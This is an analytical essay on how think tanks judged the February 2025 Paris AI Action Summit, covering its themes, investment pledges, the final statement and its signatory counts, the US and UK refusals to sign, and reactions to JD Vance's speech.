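# How think tanks judged the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

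## What happened in Paris, and who passed judgement on it?

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series, after Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and South Korea's in Seoul in May 2024. Some sixty countries and international bodies signed a non-binding statement at the end of the Paris meeting, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Over the next few weeks, many think tanks published assessments of the summit, most of which compared it with the two earlier ones.

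### Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley summit dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and the severe harm that might result if people misused them or lost control of them. The governments present, including the United States and China, signed a joint Bletchley Declaration on these risks. Accounts differ on the number of signatories. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget 2024) gives twenty-eight countries. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* (Laura Caroli) gives twenty-nine signatories, which is the same list plus the European Union. *Can Europe get big tech on board at Paris AI Action Summit?* (Cole 2024) gives twenty-five, which looks like a mistake.

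Pouget considers the most substantial products of the British and American push to be the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, and voluntary promises from leading AI companies. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) lists Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada and France as countries that had set up or announced an institute. Singapore and the European Union's AI Office did similar work and joined the others in an international network in November 2024.

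The Seoul summit was smaller. Caroli counts eleven signatories to its declaration, and China was not among them. South Korea dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name and made innovation and inclusion core themes, beginning the broadening for which many critics later blamed France. The lasting result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen AI companies signed voluntarily (Csernatoni 2024, *The AI Governance Arms Race*). The companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a company sets out how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. They were to publish these in time for the Paris summit, and according to Caroli many did.

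Governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the work. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* reports that 96 experts contributed, with an advisory panel of representatives from thirty countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. They published an interim version in May 2024 and the full one at the end of January 2025, less than two weeks before the leaders met. It reviews the science on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries, and what techniques exist to reduce them. Its experts wrote that developers "still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate". They made no policy recommendations and left governments to decide how to respond to the findings. Paris was the first occasion on which governments could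 have decided this together.

### Five themes in place of one

President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, Anne Bouverot, ran the preparations with a steering committee, working groups and open calls for ideas. The law firm summary in Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* and the programme in the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* give the five themes that came out of this:

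1. Public interest AI: open public infrastructure for social, economic and environmental purposes.
2. The future of work: uses of AI that raise both productivity and well-being.
3. Innovation and culture: support for AI businesses that work with the rest of the economy, the creative industries above all.
4. Trust in AI: ways of building trust that rest on a scientific consensus about safety and security.
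5. Global governance: international arrangements that are effective and also inclusive.

Frontier safety had been the whole business of Bletchley. In Paris it came under the fourth heading.

Pouget traced the French position to a report by the government's own AI commission, whose leader also organised the summit. The commission largely dismissed the dangers of frontier models as hype, and it suspected that rules made in the name of safety would protect the leading companies, most of them American. As an example, it cited a US executive order that required American computing providers to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, which it read as an attempt to slow foreign developers and make economic espionage easier. Macron had long wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China, and France had a promising AI company in Mistral. France had also nearly blocked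 the EU's AI Act while trying to weaken its rules on powerful models, so the turn of February 2025 was no surprise to anyone who had followed French policy.

### 10 and 11 February

The official programme began on 6 February with several days of scientific and cultural events. Caroli estimated that about a hundred side events took place around it over some ten days. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet compared the French design to the yearly UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate in the middle of a very large fair.

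Monday 10 February was for companies, researchers and civil society, who met in the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris. The timetable in Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025) listed demonstrations by the heads of Google and Mistral late in the day, with Macron to close the proceedings at half past five. Macron described AI as a force for progress and promoted France's nuclear electricity for powering data centres. A dinner for leaders and prominent AI figures followed at the Élysée Palace.

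The heads of state and government held their plenary session on Tuesday 11 February. Vice President JD Vance gave his first foreign address there and warned against "excessive regulation" of AI (Adamson and Madhani, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, Associated Press, 2025). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke directly after Vance, who did not stay to listen. China sent a vice premier, identified as Zhang Guoqing by the Associated Press (2025) and as Ding Xuexiang in RAND's commentary *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025).

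The Paris summit differed from Bletchley in scale as much as in subject. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, while France received more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. (The French foreign ministry's lower figure, "more than 800", dates from before the event.) Caroli thought the larger attendance made agreement much harder to reach but served France's other purpose of interesting investors in French AI.

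### The money

France achieved that purpose, at least on paper. Its headline figure was €109 billion of investment in AI in France over the following years. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) describes this as private investment, which is easy to miss in accounts that say France is "committing" the sum. Csernatoni gives the pledge as $124 billion, at the May 2025 exchange rate, and Campos and Touzet give it as $112 billion, at the February rate.

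The European figures are harder to keep apart because people added them up in different ways. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of more than sixty European companies and investors, pledged €150 billion. Von der Leyen then announced InvestAI, a €50 billion European Commission programme, and presented the two together as €200 billion, so adding InvestAI to that total counts it twice. The Commission also had about €8 billion for "AI factories", public supercomputing centres where European firms can develop models. Campos and Touzet include this money in their figure of €58 billion for the Commission alone. All of these sums were promises. For comparison, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, weeks earlier.

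France launched Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI, at the summit. Shrivastava explains in *Paris AI Action Summit* that it started with $400 million from the French government, philanthropies and companies including Google and Salesforce, and that its founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Some sources give the starting sum and others the target. Public interest came first in the list of themes, but even the fund's target is little more than two per cent of the French investment figure, and the starting sum is less than half of one per cent.

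### What the institutes had asked for

Several think tanks said publicly before the summit what they wanted from it. They wanted different things, and how an author judges Paris depends a good deal on which of these standards they apply.

Pouget, who was then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, was the most sympathetic to France. In July 2024 he argued that its message of openness would appeal to the many governments whose main worry about AI is missing out on it. The policy researcher Jam Kraprayoon reported the same worry among officials in Southeast Asia at a Brookings webinar a week after the summit, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). But Pouget thought the French vision "needs some polishing". France had to convince others that it was not merely looking after its own AI companies. It also had to say what it would do about risk, since public and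 expert opinion both favoured caution and France had itself signed the declarations on grave dangers. He suggested that it emphasise risks that concerned more countries, such as the concentration of power over AI, lost jobs, and the erasure of languages and cultures. He thought that going back on what it had already agreed would only antagonise allies.

Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe, the endowment's Brussels centre, applied a much stricter standard in October 2024. She called the summits "pageantry", where leaders issued symbolic declarations and collected voluntary promises that companies could pick from as they liked. She wanted summits to lead to binding international agreements, and said Bletchley and Seoul had failed to do so. She expected Paris to do worse, because France had already played safety down. Her standard is reasonable for the series as a whole, but it does little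 to distinguish one summit from another.

The most detailed requests came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and security institute in Washington. Depp, Egan and colleagues (2024) wrote *Guidance for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris* after the French government invited experts to comment on the agenda. They asked governments to invest together in model evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do before its release. Developers and outside testers ran these tests very differently, and a small change of method could alter the result. They also wanted agreement on thresholds of training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Such a threshold picks out the few models that deserve scrutiny and leaves most developers alone, and governments can adopt it before they agree on which capabilities are coming. To make any agreement credible, they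 recommended research into verification, so that a state or company could prove what it was training without revealing its secrets.

Their last piece of advice was to avoid "the trap of negotiating a single, consensus statement" and to work on practical outcomes. France negotiated a single statement, but it also had practical outcomes, including Current AI and a coalition of 91 governments, companies and organisations on AI's environmental effects. Neither concerned testing or verifying frontier models.

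In *AI Action summit in Paris* (Soder, 2025), published three days before the summit opened, Lisa Soder of interface, a European think tank on technology policy, asked the summit to check whether companies had kept the promises made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. This was a modest request, and the hosts had the power to meet it. She argued that if nobody rewards compliance, the least responsible companies gain an advantage and end up setting the standard for the rest. She granted that innovation, culture and public services were important subjects, but objected that each addition to the agenda made it harder to bind the few firms behind the greatest risks.

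Other authors were hardly concerned with frontier safety. In *AI Action Summit 2025*, written for the Centre for European Policy in Germany, Küsters and Vöpel wanted a clear strategy for European AI. A summit full of investment pledges comes much closer to that than to what Soder or Csernatoni wanted. Kerry and colleagues thought it premature to centralise AI governance and preferred many overlapping networks. On their view, a failure to agree in any one forum does limited damage.

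### Who wrote the verdicts

Few institutes took an institutional position on the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London body that studies how data and AI affect society, did so in a statement. Most of the other verdicts are the views of the individuals who signed them.

Caroli's question-and-answer piece for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a foreign-policy institute in Washington, is partly reporting, drawing on what European officials had told the centre. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, discussed the outcome in a podcast whose speakers gave their own opinions. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published two guest commentaries, the one by Campos and Touzet and *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. RUSI noted under the first that the views were the authors' and not its own,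 so the judgement that the summit was a setback should not be attributed to the institute.

The publication dates also matter. Two pieces appeared on 11 February, within hours of Vance's speech: *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, and *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab. Torchio's *The Paris Summit* (2025), written for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, followed three days later. RAND, the American research organisation, published its commentary on 28 February, after Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

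Neither Carnegie nor the Brookings Institution, both large American think tanks, appears to have published an article in February or March 2025 that judged the finished summit. Brookings published an essay by Kerry and colleagues on 10 February, but they wrote it before the summit. At the Brookings webinar, Paris came up only in passing, when Kraprayoon, a guest from another institute, spoke of a "vibe shift" towards security and innovation. Csernatoni touched on the summit in her May 2025 paper on EU policy. Brookings did not publish a fuller retrospective until April 2026, when *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) compared Paris with the New Delhi summit that followed it.

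## Was the statement worth signing, and why did the US and UK refuse?

The columnist Parmy Olson counted 799 words in the Paris statement and said she had to squint to find anything about safety. The institutes disagree mostly about what the statement commits anyone to.

### What the signatories agreed

The summit's official text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists six priorities in its third paragraph but sets no targets or dates for them. The priorities are: wider access to AI, so that poorer countries do not fall further behind; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; sustainability; and better coordination of international governance.

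The first of three measures is the "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", the fund launched as Current AI. A footnote lists nine founding countries: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. The platform is meant to support work on data, model development, auditing, computing power and training.

The second measure concerns energy, which the participants discussed for the first time at one of these summits. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency. According to Climate Action, the agency's head, Fatih Birol, announced in Paris that the observatory would open on 10 April and collect data on AI's electricity needs. The third measure is a network of observatories on jobs, to help governments anticipate how AI will affect workplaces and training. Both of these measures produce information. The platform is the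 only one of the three that involves spending money, and signing the statement did not oblige anyone to contribute to it.

On governance, the signatories called for a "global reflection" and took note of discussions elsewhere. They also reaffirmed a promise to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, but governments had already made that promise in the United Nations' Global Digital Compact.

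Only one paragraph of the statement, three sentences long, deals with safety. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and pledged to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the document. Reporters Without Borders, whose reaction appears in the Press Council of South Africa's *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, welcomed the mention because the Seoul Declaration had none, but found no practical steps to go with it.

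The statement has nothing on frontier AI, the safety institutes or the International AI Safety Report. The most awkward omission is the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe. At Seoul, governments agreed to identify these thresholds and hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit. The newsletter Transformer, in *Leaked*, pointed out that the Paris text does not mention them or set out any plan for agreeing on them later. Even someone who does not fear catastrophic AI can count this as a failure, because the governments had set themselves a task and, at the deadline, did not even record that it was unfinished.

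France had settled nearly all of this wording well before the leaders arrived. Transformer published a draft dated 30 January that is almost identical to the final text. The Council of the European Union (2025) circulated another copy on 7 February, which differs from the other two versions in one substantive sentence. In that copy, the participants "have worked towards a mapping" of AI governance instead of taking note of discussions. Neither the experts who criticized the leaked draft nor the American government got the text changed in those last days.

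### How many signed

News reports and commentaries give at least five different totals, and the official lists explain most of them.

- **57 countries.** The French president's press office issued a list on 11 February with 58 numbered countries, but Estonia is on it twice. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, use this figure. The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'* also has 57, but only because it counts the Vatican separately.
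- **58 countries.** The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published has Estonia once and adds Cambodia.
- **60 signatories.** These are the 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission.
- **61.** Caroli gives "61 countries and regional blocs". Neither official list adds up to this. The Élysée did say that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit, according to a Guardian report in the Irish Examiner, *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, so a late signature may lie behind the figure, or simply a miscount.
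- **63 signatories.** Climate Action took 61 as the number of countries and added the two unions on top.

The French list then continues to number 73 because it also includes bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD, Sciences Po, the AI company Hugging Face and several non-profit groups. The best short count is 58 countries and two regional bodies.

Caroli called the Paris statement the most inclusive of the three summit statements because she counted 61 signatories, compared with 29 at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul. The ranking is right, but the Seoul figure exaggerates the gap because it covers only the leaders' declaration. Ministers at Seoul adopted a second statement, which considerably more countries backed and which contains the promise on thresholds.

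The totals also depend on the guest lists. Nearly every country at Bletchley signed. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, counted ninety countries invited to Paris. About a third of them did not sign, including the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies.

### What the institutes made of it

Ray gave the most favourable assessment. Critics of Bletchley had complained that developing countries were there for show. Ray argued that in Paris, countries of the Global South became "architects of the emerging AI order". Her evidence is India's role as co-chair, the length of the guest list and the backing for Current AI. The backing for Current AI supports her argument well, since five of the nine founders named in the statement are in Africa, Asia or Latin America. But Ray identifies no obligation towards poorer countries in the statement,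 and it contains none. The signatories stressed the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build AI capacity but did not say who would pay for it.

Caroli agreed about the breadth, but thought the concrete actions "comparatively few" and found no substantial commitment on the environment. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique linked the breadth to the shortage of concrete actions. She told Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that when so many countries draft a text together, they tend to end up with platitudes. She argued that words like "sustainable" and "inclusive" mean nothing unless the signatories share an understanding of them, and she doubted that they did. Her explanation is plausible, but it understates the hosts' responsibility. Whatever bargaining took place before 30 January, France also had its own reasons for wanting little about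 risk in the document.

Before the statement was official, the Ada Lovelace Institute called it "not strong enough", as UKTN reported in *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute*, and complained that it dropped the safety commitments of the earlier summits. The institute's director, Gaia Marcus, made the argument most fully in press comments quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and US refuse to sign inclusive AI statement*. She said the statement offered no tools for holding technology companies accountable for harm, and that the gap was growing between the safety the public expects and what governments do to regulate. The text supports her first point, since it places no duty on companies.

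Marcus did see two alternatives worth having. One was the Coalition for Sustainable AI, the environmental grouping launched alongside the statement. The other was the public-interest foundation, if it got enough support and kept "real independence". She saw such public investment as a way to avoid paying "extortionate rent" to a few large companies for a generation.

AlgorithmWatch, a German and Swiss group that campaigns on automated decision-making, agreed with Marcus about the foundation but not about the coalition. In *AI Action Summit in Paris – a missed opportunity?*, its directors Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp welcomed Current AI as a sign that some of the money was going to the right place. They declined to join the coalition, which they considered window-dressing because its founding document contains no enforceable obligation and stresses that every effort is voluntary. Marcus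 credited the coalition for its direction, while Müller and Spielkamp judged it by what it required of its members. The summit statement does not bind its signatories either.

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of the AI industry, attended the summit as delegates. They supported the French plan for a public-interest AI ecosystem but expected it to fail unless governments also confronted a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". The statement spends half a line on avoiding market concentration and proposes no measure to achieve it. Kak and Myers West also wanted employees to have a decisive say in whether and how employers use AI, while the signatories offered "social dialogue" and observatories. Finally, Kak and Myers West objected to the prominence of military AI at the summit. The statement excludes military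 AI through a footnote limiting its scope to civil uses.

All of these critics wanted a better statement, but the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, went further and urged countries not to sign. Caroli reports that the institute considered the text extremely vague and unambitious. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Olson that the statement should have responded to the security concerns in the International AI Safety Report and replaced voluntary commitments with requirements, so that companies would have to test new systems before release and share the results.

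That advice can be disputed. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that statements matter much less than institutions and money, and that Paris had produced both. Refusing to sign would not have restored the thresholds either, as the British example shows. For most governments, then, signing had almost no drawbacks and endorsed some reasonable aims. It was a worse choice for a government that cared chiefly about frontier safety, because the statement offered nothing it wanted and signing would have meant silently accepting that the Seoul deadline had passed.

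### The American refusal

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign. Explanations are based on a speech, a few press reports citing unnamed sources, and a good deal of inference.

Vance's speech is the only on-the-record evidence of why the US refused. He warned against excessive regulation and said that AI must stay free of "ideological bias". Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, treats these remarks as the American explanation. *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a news report on the site Unique Tokens, quotes an official from a signatory country, who was present at the talks, as saying that language about multilateralism put the Americans off. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, The Times reported on the first day that Washington wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental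 impact or the United Nations. Caroli adds inclusivity and diversity to the list, with the word "reportedly" and no named source.

It helps to set these objections beside the text.

| Objection | Evidence for it | What the statement contains |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateralism | An unnamed official, in Unique Tokens | A priority on coordinating international governance |
| The United Nations | The Times, cited at RUSI | The General Assembly, the Global Digital Compact, UNESCO |
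| The environment | The Times; CSIS | A priority on sustainability and the energy observatory |
| Inclusivity and diversity | CSIS, from unnamed reports | "Inclusive" in the title; gender equality and linguistic diversity |
| Existential risk | The Times | Nothing |
| Excessive regulation | Vance's speech, in Hallam | Nothing; the word "regulation" does not occur |

The first four objections are consistent with the statement's text, though the evidence for all four comes from press reports. They are also consistent with the politics of a new US administration that was hostile to diversity programmes at home. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data was unsurprised by the refusal for that reason. Transformer had predicted it days before the summit, because the draft contained the same wording.

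The objection about existential risk is odd, because the draft of 30 January does not mention it. If The Times was right, France had already met one of the American conditions. The objection about regulation is odder still, because Vance was attacking European laws such as the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, and a non-binding statement adds nothing to either. Regulation was the only reason an American official gave in public, and it explains this refusal poorly.

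Olson suggested that another motive was growing American anxiety about China after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January. China signed the statement, and Vance warned his audience against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. But this is Olson's guess, and the previous American administration had signed alongside China at Bletchley.

### The British refusal

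Britain gave nearly the same reason for refusing to sign over five months. On 11 February, a spokesman for the prime minister said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025). Lord Vallance, the science minister, gave the same reason in a written answer on 26 February (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Baroness Twycross (2025), another minister, used almost the same words in a letter of 24 July. All three added that Britain agreed with much of the declaration or remained close to France.

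Britain's objection is a fair description of the text but less convincing as a reason to refuse. The paragraph on governance is vague, and the phrase "national security" does not appear. But the footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI describes this as the approach of previous summits, which Britain had hosted or helped to run. The government also never identified a passage it wanted changed. In February, Vallance was asked, among other things, whether Britain would suggest amendments, and his reply contained none. When Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords on 29 April which words the government had wanted to remove, he offered to write to her with the details, according to the Parallel Parliament record, *AI* (2025).

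Campos and Touzet offered the most generous interpretation, which was that Britain's refusal, together with its continued spending on its safety institute, could be read as a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley and turn safety expertise into a competitive advantage. The official reason is compatible with this, and the prime minister's office did say that safety must be "baked into AI from the outset". But the obvious complaint for a government defending Bletchley was that the thresholds were missing, and British ministers did not make it. Campos and Touzet also hoped for a British and European bloc on AI risk, although the European Union and all its member states had just signed the statement that Britain rejected.

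Tasioulas and colleagues at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI interpreted the UK's refusal as strategic alignment with the United States, combined with an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. This became the common view. In November, Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) still described the decision as part of a turn towards American priorities. Even Chatham House's *After Paris* (2025), a podcast of 14 February, pairs the two countries in its subtitle, which is a question about whether they are leaving Europe behind.

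The British prime minister's spokesman said "This isn't about the US" and told reporters that he was not aware of the American position. It is hard to believe that he was unaware of it, since newspapers had been reporting the American objections since the day before. In Unique Tokens, a person close to the British government called the wording "too restrictive". This contradicts the official complaint that the text did too little, and it sounds much more like the American objections.

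Two facts count against the idea that Britain simply copied the United States. Politico reported on Monday 10 February that Britain would not sign, so the decision came before Vance's speech, although Washington's objections were already known. Britain also joined a statement on cybersecurity and the Coalition for Sustainable AI at the same summit, even though the environment was supposedly one of the things that Washington could not accept.

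Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British safety institute, had described a more likely calculation to Transformer the week before. He thought the draft consisted of platitudes, with nothing concrete on research or government testing. If the Americans declined to sign it, he said, Britain should strongly consider declining too. On this account, both explanations apply, because the statement offered Britain too little to justify a disagreement with Washington. No document confirms that ministers reasoned this way, but it fits their conduct better than either explanation alone.

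Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, warned in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and trustworthy AI. This was a prediction, written on the day of the refusal. The work that had earned Britain its reputation shows little sign of damage. Opinio Juris, although critical of the change of policy, reports that the British institute still tests models for chemical, biological and cyber risks and leads or co-leads much of the international network's work. Britain also gave up little on misinformation, Dudfield's own subject, because the signatories had promised only to "keep addressing" the risks.

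## How did they read Vance's speech and the move away from safety?

The French hosts had largely moved the summit away from safety before Vance spoke, for about fifteen minutes, on the morning of 11 February. Many commentators nonetheless treat his speech as the moment when the summit series gave up on safety. Neither Macron nor von der Leyen argued for safety in their own speeches.

### The speech

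Vance (2025) opened *Remarks* by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety, which had been the subject of the Bletchley summit. He then made four main points. The Trump administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" worldwide and make the United States the partner of choice for other countries. It would oppose excessive regulation, which he said could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". It would keep AI free of ideological bias and censorship, and it would follow a "pro-worker growth path", in which AI makes people more productive and never replaces them.

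Vance invited other countries to copy the American approach if it suited them, but also said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He criticised two EU laws by name, both of which deal with present harms. He said that the Digital Services Act forced American firms to police "so-called misinformation", and that the GDPR cost small firms so much that some blocked European users. He did not mention the AI Act, which contains the EU's rules for frontier models.

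Commentators took Vance's argument about incumbents most seriously. He said that the people who demand the strictest rules are very often those who already dominate the market, so leaders should ask whom a safety regulation would benefit. The French government's AI commission had voiced the same suspicion a year earlier. But Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, replied that large technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. Vance gave no example of a safety rule that an incumbent had asked for, and even a good example would only be a reason to examine that rule closely, not evidence that the danger behind it was imaginary.

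*The Paris AI Summit*, by the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, argues that several of Vance's own premises support regulation. If he cares about fair markets, they argue, he should want vigorous antitrust enforcement. He had once called for the break-up of Google, but the administration was retreating from such enforcement. They add that if he wants AI to help workers, he needs incentives for tools that assist people instead of replacing them, and unions strong enough to influence how employers use AI. Vance promised American workers "a seat at the table" in major policy decisions and the best training in the world, but no policies of this kind.

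Vance mentioned safety five times and made a concession only in the last, when he said that the focus on opportunity did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". He used the word "risk" only when discussing leaders who are too averse to it, small firms at risk of fines, and innovators who should take more of it. He also promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". This acknowledged that AI can be dangerous, but he attributed the danger to who holds the technology. He described Lafayette's sabre the same way in his closing story, as a weapon "dangerous in the wrong hands".

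Little in Vance's speech surprised specialists. Brundage found its warnings about overregulation and its emphasis on American leadership roughly in line with expectations, as he wrote in *Emergency blog post* at the airport on the way home.

### Macron and von der Leyen

Macron had spoken the day before and described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, supports creativity, and shields children and teenagers. Caroli of CSIS noticed that he did not mention fundamental rights, trustworthiness or human-centred AI as part of that model, though they had been the basis of EU policy since a European Commission white paper of 2020. DFRLab reported that Macron also told the audience Europe would "simplify" its rules and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world".

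Macron and Vance wanted much the same thing on energy. Vance complained that too many allies were driving reliable power off their grids. Macron had already promoted French nuclear power with a joke at Trump's expense, saying that France had no need to drill because there "it's 'plug, baby, plug'" (Euronews, 2025).

Von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, acknowledged frontier AI more fully than either of the two men. She called the meeting "the third Summit on AI safety" and said that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year. But these remarks introduced a speech about speed, in which she said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that this one was "focused on action". She wanted Europe to embrace "a way of life where AI is everywhere", according to Reuters' *Quotes from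 EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit*.

Caroli concluded that the Trump administration agreed with Macron on giving less weight to rights and risks and more to opportunity, light regulation and investment. She thought Vance's early exit symbolised the distance between Washington and Brussels, but found it odd because von der Leyen's speech was as optimistic as his. Mark Scott of DFRLab reached a similar view the same day, arguing that competition had become the "North Star" for lawmakers everywhere, including the EU's, which until recently had been the model for strict AI rules.

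The speeches support both of them, but also show that Vance did not cause the European turn, because Macron spoke first. Tasioulas and his co-authors saw a "Trump factor" nudging the EU towards the American model, citing the Commission's decision to abandon the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on compensation for people harmed by AI. The work programme containing that decision is dated 11 February, the day of Vance's speech, so officials must have settled it earlier. Fear of American tariffs may have influenced them. But Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had told the EU in September 2024 to cut red tape, and the Commission had announced in January that it would.

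### What it meant for Europe

People could agree with Vance about risk and still disagree with him about who should lead. Pablo Chavez, a former policy executive at Google and Microsoft, wrote about this for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington. He explained that Macron's "third way" differs from ordinary technological sovereignty, where a country keeps its models, data and computing in domestic hands. Macron wanted a network of countries that rely on one another, and so rely less on the United States and China. India was the partner he most wanted, and the French data-centre plan, with money from the United Arab Emirates and Canada, was a possible first example of this approach.

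Chavez thought American policy had provoked this. The Biden administration had written a rule limiting exports of advanced chips to most countries, and Trump had not yet revoked it. Chavez wanted Washington to build on Vance's offer of partnership with joint investment, technology transfers and shared work on security. Otherwise, he warned, "America First" might become "America Alone". Vance's speech does contain the offer, but it also promises that the most powerful systems will be built in the United States with American chips, which leaves partners as customers. Chavez's proposal would have required a more generous policy than the one Vance announced.

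In its commentary of 28 February, RAND said little about the quarrel. It argued that Europe has chosen "selective specialization", with European firms concentrating on AI for particular industries, on many languages, and on products that comply with European rules, rather than trying to match American companies across the board. Its main example is the French company Mistral, which was worth €5.8 billion within two years of its founding. Mistral's founders had worked at DeepMind and Meta, and RAND saw their return as a possible reversal of Europe's loss of talent. Von der Leyen's emphasis on "industry-specific applications" fits this reading well.

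The commentary acknowledges that Europe has less than ten per cent of the world market for chip design and manufacturing, that its power grids are old, and that its AI funding is modest by American standards. It is too hopeful in counting Intel's €30 billion factory in Magdeburg among the "concrete steps" towards independence. Intel put that project on hold in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. Its argument also has a tension, because if compliance with strict rules is one of Europe's selling points, the lighter rules that France, Germany and Italy were asking for would make that compliance less valuable.

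Others answered Vance directly. *Regulate or stagnate*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), accepted that overregulation can hold back innovation but argued that the problem was a patchwork of different rules. Torchio and co-author Francesco Tasin urged the EU to keep enforcing the Digital Services Act and the GDPR and not to withdraw the liability directive.

Csernatoni made the fullest reply in her Carnegie paper of 20 May, three months after the first verdicts. By then the Commission had shelved the AI liability directive, so she could describe a deregulatory turn instead of predicting one. The directive would have created a "presumption of causality", so victims would no longer have had to prove every step by which an AI system harmed them. She argued that without it, gaps remain in liability for discrimination, violations of personal rights and purely financial losses.

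Csernatoni's main point was that deregulation would not solve Europe's main problems, which are a lack of investment and dependence on American cloud companies. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, against $68 billion in the United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider holds 2 per cent. Her argument is persuasive about what Europe should fix first, but it does not fully refute Vance, because the rules may be part of the reason investors stay away. She concedes that Europe's reputation for strictness, deserved or not, deters founders and investors.

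### The case for the speech

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute published the most detailed defence. (The institute's page of press coverage, *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*, identifies him as the author.) Thierer presents a choice between the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a technology is safe before they may use it, and "permissionless innovation", under which they may go ahead unless someone shows serious harm. He credits Vance with committing the United States to the second.

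Thierer describes the earlier summits as gloomy gatherings where "anti-innovation interest groups" tried to slow or pause AI. He says the Biden administration shared their outlook, and that its executive order and "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" treated AI chiefly as a source of danger. Trump revoked the order in his first week, and in Thierer's view Vance's speech completed the change a month later. Thierer cites Europe as a warning, arguing that twenty-five years of accumulating digital regulation, now including the AI Act, have discouraged investment and left the continent with few leading companies.

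Finally, R Street Institute's Thierer argues that if regulation weakens Western companies, China and other autocratic states will fill the gap, harming free speech, privacy and civil rights as well as the economy. He therefore reads Vance's speech as an invitation for Europe to adopt a better policy and join the United States against authoritarian uses of AI.

Business agreed. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift".

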